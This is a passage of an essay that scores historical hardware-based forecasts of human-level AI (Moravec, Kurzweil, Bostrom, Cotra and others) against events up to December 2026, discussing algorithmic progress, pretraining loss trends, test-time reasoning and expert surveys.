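| MIRI | Matching existing models | 16- to 60-fold | 2025–2027 |

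The last row uses the rate for matching a known result, but a forecast of new abilities needs the rate at the frontier. Matching a result is easier than producing it for the first time, partly because a later model can learn from the stronger model's answers. The low rates can understate progress because they come from small models. Patel and Han suggest that better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot detect.

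Gundlach and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that the value of an algorithmic improvement can depend on the amount of compute. They compared transformers, the design behind modern language models, with an older design, the LSTM. By Epoch AI's reading of their results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The same invention therefore appears to improve as developers spend more each year, even if nobody invents anything else. Cotra's method multiplies hardware growth by algorithmic progress as if they were independent, but if spending stopped growing, some of the algorithmic progress would stop too.

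This evidence relies on a long extrapolation, because their LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations and they extended the results to 10²³. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also argues that the effect is small in the measurements AI companies probably make, because a company that compares its methods with those of a few months ago has not increased its compute much since then. The effect is larger in historical studies that compare a modern model with one from 2012.

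### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose dialogue had also criticised Moravec's forecasts, thought Cotra's method would be unreliable even with better growth rates. He argued that AI would use computation differently from a brain, so the amount a brain uses reveals little about how much AI needs. He compared the method to predicting AI's arrival by asking when computers could draw 20 watts, roughly the power a brain runs on. He also expected new methods that a steady rate of algorithmic progress would not capture, just as nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 however much they spent.

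Astral Codex Ten replied in 2026 that no such break had occurred and that scaling laws had mostly held. It also found that the choice of biological guide mattered little, because the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out. The model gave almost the same date when it used only the human brain and tasks lasting hours to days.

The first reply is good evidence that progress can be smooth enough to extrapolate. The second does not answer Yudkowsky, because the remaining guide is still a brain estimate and he doubted all such estimates. By early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take a person a few seconds and were close to handling tasks that take a day, but they had not reached human-level ability in general. A planning range of seconds was therefore too short, while the other requirements remain untested.

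Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late. He expected AI before the 2050s because he thought either existing methods would succeed sooner or researchers would find better ones in the meantime. So far, existing methods have improved faster than Cotra expected. The best defence of her forecast is that growth was so fast that even a large error in its brain estimate changed the date by only a few years.

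### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, new data showed that even a well-measured trend can change speed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published data on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn from a huge body of text. He argued that the quality of this prediction is central to progress in AI.

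*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to 14%. Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, helped analyse the data.

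Standard scaling laws are power laws, which suggest that if compute grows by the same factor every year, loss falls by the same percentage each year, and so by smaller and smaller amounts. Making loss fall seven times as fast through compute alone would take about seven years' worth of growth in one year, which at 4.1-fold a year is an increase of nearly 20,000-fold. Something other than a sudden increase in chips must explain most of the change.

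gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a plain explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then the results of two years of research arrived together around March 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The earlier rate may therefore have been unusually slow, which makes the later one look more dramatic. It would be unwise to extend the new rate for years on the strength of nine months of data from one company.

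The measurements may also be flawed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which can alter the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. The sample of unseen code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but accepted that it was possible.

Loss can also be a poor guide to ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Nobody would build such a model by accident, but a developer who wanted a worse score could use subtler methods.

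Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who responded to the graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Scaling laws can predict a planned model's loss, but to predict when a capability will arrive, forecasters also need to know what a model with that loss can do.

### Reasoning at the time of use

Models with similar pretraining loss can differ substantially in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. This is how models like o3 learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

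Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o3 scores 147 on the index, so the scores Lorica cites seem to be on a similar scale. If they are, the 22-point gap equals nearly four years of progress at the slower rate.

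Some of this gain still comes from training compute, but the usual formula does not count it. A model generates many attempts during reinforcement learning, and the compute this takes depends on their number and length. Epoch AI says that developers publish too little about post-training to estimate how fast its compute is growing. The study by Mertens and colleagues does not settle the matter either, because its data end in March 2025 and its top model, GPT-4.5, was not a reasoning model.

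The rest of the gain comes from the computation a model does while someone is using it. A model the size of Llama-3.1-405B does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it does about 100 times as many, although its training compute is the same. A forecaster therefore has to consider the price of running the model as well as the price of training it. Operations per second, the metric that Moravec and Kurzweil used, also matters again, because a faster machine can do more reasoning before the user needs an answer.

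Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures of AI ability and found one in three of them. The exception was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions.

Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but one that leaves out reinforcement learning (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a forecaster who waited for pretraining compute to reach a threshold would miss its arrival.

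According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), some models improve with extra computation only up to the largest amount they used on a single task during training, while others keep improving well beyond it. The abilities of the second kind depend on how much computation a user allows for a problem, so a test that allows little can miss what the same model could do with more.

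## The forecasts scored against what happened

Forecasters predicted hardware milestones much more accurately than human-level AI. All five forecasts of when the world's fastest computer would reach a given speed were right to within three years. Forecasts of when $1,000 would buy a given amount of computing power were off by up to twenty years. Both forecast dates for human-level AI that have already passed were wrong. Most of the others fall between 2028 and the 2050s, so they could not yet be scored in December 2026.

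### Scoring rules

A capability date counts as right if a machine did what the forecaster named around that year. Some forecasters named a specific test, such as the imitation game. For those who wrote only of human-level intelligence, the standard is a machine that can do nearly all the work people do, physical as well as mental. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses an easier standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which doesn't require physical abilities. The system must beat 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

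A range counts as right if the event falls inside it. Otherwise, the error is the number of years between the event and the nearer end of the range. Armstrong and Sotala instead reduced each range to its midpoint. Under their rule, AI Impacts' hardware date of 2022 to 2029 would become 2025 and would already count as a failure.

A forecaster who gave only a hardware date gets no capability score. For example, treating Waltz's 2017 date as a prediction of AI would be unfair because he expected the software to take much longer.

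Budgets rise with US consumer prices. For the fastest computers, an operation is one step of 64-bit arithmetic, as in the LINPACK rankings. For cheap chips, it is one step of 16- or 32-bit arithmetic, which is closer to what AI programs use. Counting operations this way favours Moravec, because counting ordinary processor instructions instead would make his 1998 hardware date more than eleven years later.

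### The forecasts and their outcomes

"Missed" means that the date passed without the ability. Forecasts stay open until the end of the last year they name.

| Forecast | Requirement | Budget | Hardware date | Reached | Capability date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10⁹ bits of storage | Not stated | 2000 | By 1999 | 2000, imitation game | 25 years late |
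| Waltz, 1988 | 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes of memory | $20 million | 2017 | Not yet | Well after 2017 | Open |
| British Telecom, 1996 | 10¹³ bytes of storage | One chip | 2025 | Not yet | 2025, record a life | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁵ bits of memory | $1,000 | 2023 | Not yet | 2029 | Open |
| De Garis, mid-1990s | 10⁹ artificial neurons | One machine | 2001 | Not by 2001 | 2001, artificial brain | Missed |
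| Son, 2010 | 3 × 10¹⁰ transistors | One chip | 2018 | 2019–2020 | 2047, IQ of 10,000 (added in 2017) | Open |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | 10⁸ logical inferences/s | State programme | 1992 | 1992 | 1992, general reasoning | Missed |
| DARPA, 1983 | 10¹² operations/s | State programme | 1990 | 1996 | 1992–1993, speech and vision | Speech on time, vision missed |
| Moravec, 1976 | 10¹² operations/s | $1 million | 1986 | By 2000 | 1988 (added in 1978) | Missed |
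| Moravec, 1978 | 10¹² operations/s | $10 million | About 1998 | By 2000 | 2010 | Missed |
| Waltz, 1988 | 10¹⁸ operations/s | $20 million | 2012 | About 2017 | Well after 2017 | Open |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations/s | $10 million | Before 2010 | By 2004 | None | – |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations/s | $1,000 | 2030 | 2017 | 2028 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations/s | $1,000 | 2020s | About 2025 | About 2038 | Open |
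| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations/s | $1,000 | 2020 | Not yet | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ operations/s | $1,000 | 2025 | Not yet | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations/s | Fastest computer | 2009 | 2012 | None | – |
| Bostrom, 1998, low | 10¹⁴ operations/s | Fastest computer | 2004–2008 | 2005 | By 2033 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998, high | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations/s | Fastest computer | 2015–2024 | 2020 | By 2033 | Open |
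| Legg, 2009 | 10¹⁸ operations/s | Fastest computer | 2020 | 2022 | 2028 (range 2018–2036) | Open |
| IBM, 2009 | 10¹⁸ operations/s | Fastest computer | 2019 | 2022 | 2019, simulated cortex in real time | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | Enough search depth | One machine | 1998 | 1997 | 1998, chess champion | One year early |
| Hsu, 1990 | 10⁹ chess positions/s | One machine | 1992 | Not by 1997 | 1992, chess champion | Five years late |
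| Hsu, 2007 | Up to 10¹⁴ Go positions/s | One machine | 2017 | Never built | 2017, Go champion | One year early, by another method |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS | $100 an hour | 2022–2029 | Not yet | None | – |
| Dettmers, 2015 | 10²¹ operations/s on HPCG | Fastest computer | 2037–2078 | Not yet | None | – |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training compute for a human-level model | Largest training run | 2050s | Not yet | 2050s | Open, probably too late |

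Moravec made both of the failed predictions of human-level intelligence, one for 1988 and the other for 2010. Ten of the predictions in the table were about something narrower, and three of these came true within three years of the predicted date: speech recognition, a chess champion (Kurzweil) and a Go champion (Hsu). In all three cases researchers could measure their progress, which they could not do for general reasoning or an artificial brain.

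### What AI systems could do in 2026

Whether the open dates look early or late depends on the kind of work. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as their example of a problem nobody can predict a solution date for, because solving it takes insight. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

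The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million award. OpenAI had released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened little more than a year after the forecast. Moravec had expected superhuman reasoning programs by the 2030s, so even his schedule looks slow for mathematics.

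Progress on software tasks is also ahead of what experts expected. METR measures how long a task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before an AI system's success rate falls below 80%. When the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its panel on April 20, 2026, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The figure for December is probably higher. The measure covers only software tasks, and success on them does not show that a system could run an office or a laboratory.

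In conversation, language models have met Turing's standard, but Kurzweil's bet is still open.

Robots are far behind Moravec's forecast. He expected the first general-purpose robots in 2010, but in 2026 manufacturers were still working on getting robots to use door handles. His 2028 date for humanlike machines may therefore turn out to be roughly right for desk work but much too early for housework.

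Most experts would call 2028 too early even for desk work. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, and a 25% chance by 2039. But the same panel's software forecast for the whole year nearly came true within three weeks, which is a reason to suspect 2050 is too late.

### Where the errors came from

The hardware date in a forecast is when the stated budget will buy enough computing power to meet the stated requirement. That date can be wrong only if the starting figure or the growth rate is wrong. The choice of requirement and budget affects whether the date is a good guide to when AI will arrive.

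In the next table, the growth column gives the years between the predicted hardware date and the year the hardware arrived, or is on course to arrive. The other columns show how far the predicted date moves, at the growth rate the forecaster assumed, if the requirement or budget in brackets replaces the forecaster's own.

| Metric | Forecast | Growth rate | Another requirement | Another budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
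| Memory | Waltz, 1988 | At least 9 | 30 (Hillis) | 22 ($1,000) |
| Transistors | Son, 2010 | 1 to 2 | 31 (synapses instead of cells) | – |
| Operations per second | Moravec, 1988 | 13 | 25 (Schwartz) | 20 ($10 million) |
| Operations per second | Kurzweil, 1999 | About 20 | 8 (Moravec) | 11 (fastest computer) |
| Operations per second | Bostrom, 1998 | 0 | 11 to 16 (low or high) | 13 to 20 (personal computer) |
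| Chess positions per second | Hsu, 1990 | At least 5 | – | – |
| TEPS | AI Impacts, 2015 | 20 to 40 | 6 (low or high) | 8 (fastest computer) |
| HPCG operations per second | Dettmers, 2015 | 19 | 60 (Carlsmith) | – |
| Training compute | Cotra, 2020 | About 20 | 7 (a thousandfold change) | – |

The brain estimate was the largest source of uncertainty for memory, transistors and HPCG. For TEPS and training compute, it was the growth rate. AI Impacts expected prices to fall faster than they did, and Cotra expected algorithms to improve more slowly than they did. For operations per second, the largest source differed by forecaster. Moravec's date depended most on his brain estimate, Kurzweil's on his growth rate and Bostrom's on his budget.

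The growth errors are better evidence than the brain-requirement column because they come from price lists and rankings. Nobody knows the brain's true requirement, so that column can only measure how much the forecasters disagree.

The metric's own effect is clearest in Moravec's 1998 forecast, where speed and memory gave the same date for a $1,000 computer to match the human brain. $1,000 in inflation-adjusted money bought enough speed by about 2025. Enough memory still cost about 600 times that budget in March 2026, and if prices keep falling by 15% a year, as they have since 2010, it will become affordable in the mid-2060s. The choice of metric now moves the date by about forty years, entirely because the prices of speed and memory stopped falling at the same rate.

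The $1,000 budget also made Moravec's forecast look more accurate than it was. Grace argued in 2015 that someone would build human-level AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, if not sooner. By 2012, the 10¹⁴ operations per second in Moravec's estimate cost only about $80,000. If the forecast is judged by when the first human-level machine could be built, the hardware Moravec thought necessary was available long before the 2020s, without the software to run on it.

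How long AI has lagged behind hardware depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used. By Bostrom's low estimate, the fastest computer matched the brain in 2005, so human-level AI is already 21 years behind the hardware. By Kurzweil's estimate, $1,000 of hardware has not yet matched the brain, so there is no lag to explain. A low estimate suggests that software progress has been slow, while a high one suggests that hardware progress has, and the dates alone can't show which estimate is right.

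Turing's forecast gives a cleaner measurement because we know when computers reached the storage he predicted and when a machine succeeded at the imitation game, about 26 years later. Part of that gap came from a shortage of hardware that Turing had not counted. Training Llama-3.1-405B, one of the models that succeeded at the game, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This would take 12,000 years on a computer running at Bostrom's low estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 14 months at Legg's 10¹⁸. Smaller models and better methods would shorten both times, but not by enough to have made such a model practical in 2005.

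### Earlier reviews

Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Of the 62 dated predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that many people may pick a date near enough to be interesting but far enough away that they won't be embarrassed if it proves wrong.

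The comparison between experts and others rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet column used for it recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession. The data were sparse, but 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

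The hardware forecasters do not fit the pattern of convenient dates very well. Of the open dates for human-level AI in the table, only Legg's was 16 to 25 years away when first published. Bostrom's was 35 years away, Kurzweil's 30, and Moravec's dates from 1988 and 1998 about 40. Kurzweil has also kept the same year since 1999 instead of postponing it. Calculating a date explicitly may make it harder to choose a convenient one, although Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s were as optimistic as anyone's.

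Two analyses found no support for a second suspicion, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and unsuitable entries and added a few missing forecasts, leaving 65. It found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI.

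For the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts behind many predictions. He found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems. The collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power, so there are no individual forecasts of another kind from those two decades to compare them with.

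### Hardware trends and expert opinion

Expert surveys offer a better comparison, and the oldest one did rather well. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The last and largest group has been right so far, while Moravec's dates from the same decade were wrong.

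Individual experts who relied on intuition did worse. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978. In 1970 he moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Among the pre-2000 predictions in AI Impacts' collection, the median date was 1988 for AI researchers and 2031 for futurists, the group most associated with hardware trends. The later median favors the futurists, but the comparison is between only seven people and eight, and the AI researchers had mostly written much earlier. Both groups predicted that AI would arrive a similar number of years after they wrote.

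Later surveys are close to the hardware forecasts. Kurzweil, Bostrom and Moravec had given dates from 2029 to about 2038. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents a poll from the early 2010s in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The median date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). This recent shift towards the hardware forecasters' dates is encouraging for Kurzweil and Legg but does not show that they were right.

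The same researchers' answers also depended heavily on the question. They gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some delay between invention and use is reasonable, but 69 years is hard to explain if the machines are better and cheaper at everything. By contrast, anyone can repeat Waltz's calculation and get the same year.

Hardware forecasts of human-level AI have not been more accurate than expert opinion, since the dates that have passed were wrong and the rest have not yet arrived. But they have been easier to correct. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets such feedback about a machine that does not exist. A forecaster who names a hardware price and speed, however, can check both every year. Good's readers in 1970 could only wait to see whether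 he was right, but Kurzweil's followers could have seen by 2010 that computing was getting cheaper more slowly than he had assumed.

### A small and connected sample

The 27 rows in the first table come from only 16 forecasters or organisations. Kurzweil and Moravec account for ten of the rows. Several rows rest on the same price trend, so success on one often implies success on another.

The forecasters also drew on one another: Waltz on Schwartz, Bostrom on Moravec, and Legg on Kurzweil. Muehlhauser found the same problem in the collection of 65 forecasts, 71% of which came from three sources: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the original database worked for MIRI, whose co-founder Yudkowsky belonged to the futurist group and whose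 website published most of the interviews. People with other contacts might have found quite different predictions.

People also repeat bold forecasts more than dull ones. AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did, so the published hardware forecasts may be more optimistic than those of most people who tried the calculation. Some famous predictions may not be genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found several timeline forecasts that the collection had missed, and thought more reading would turn up many others.
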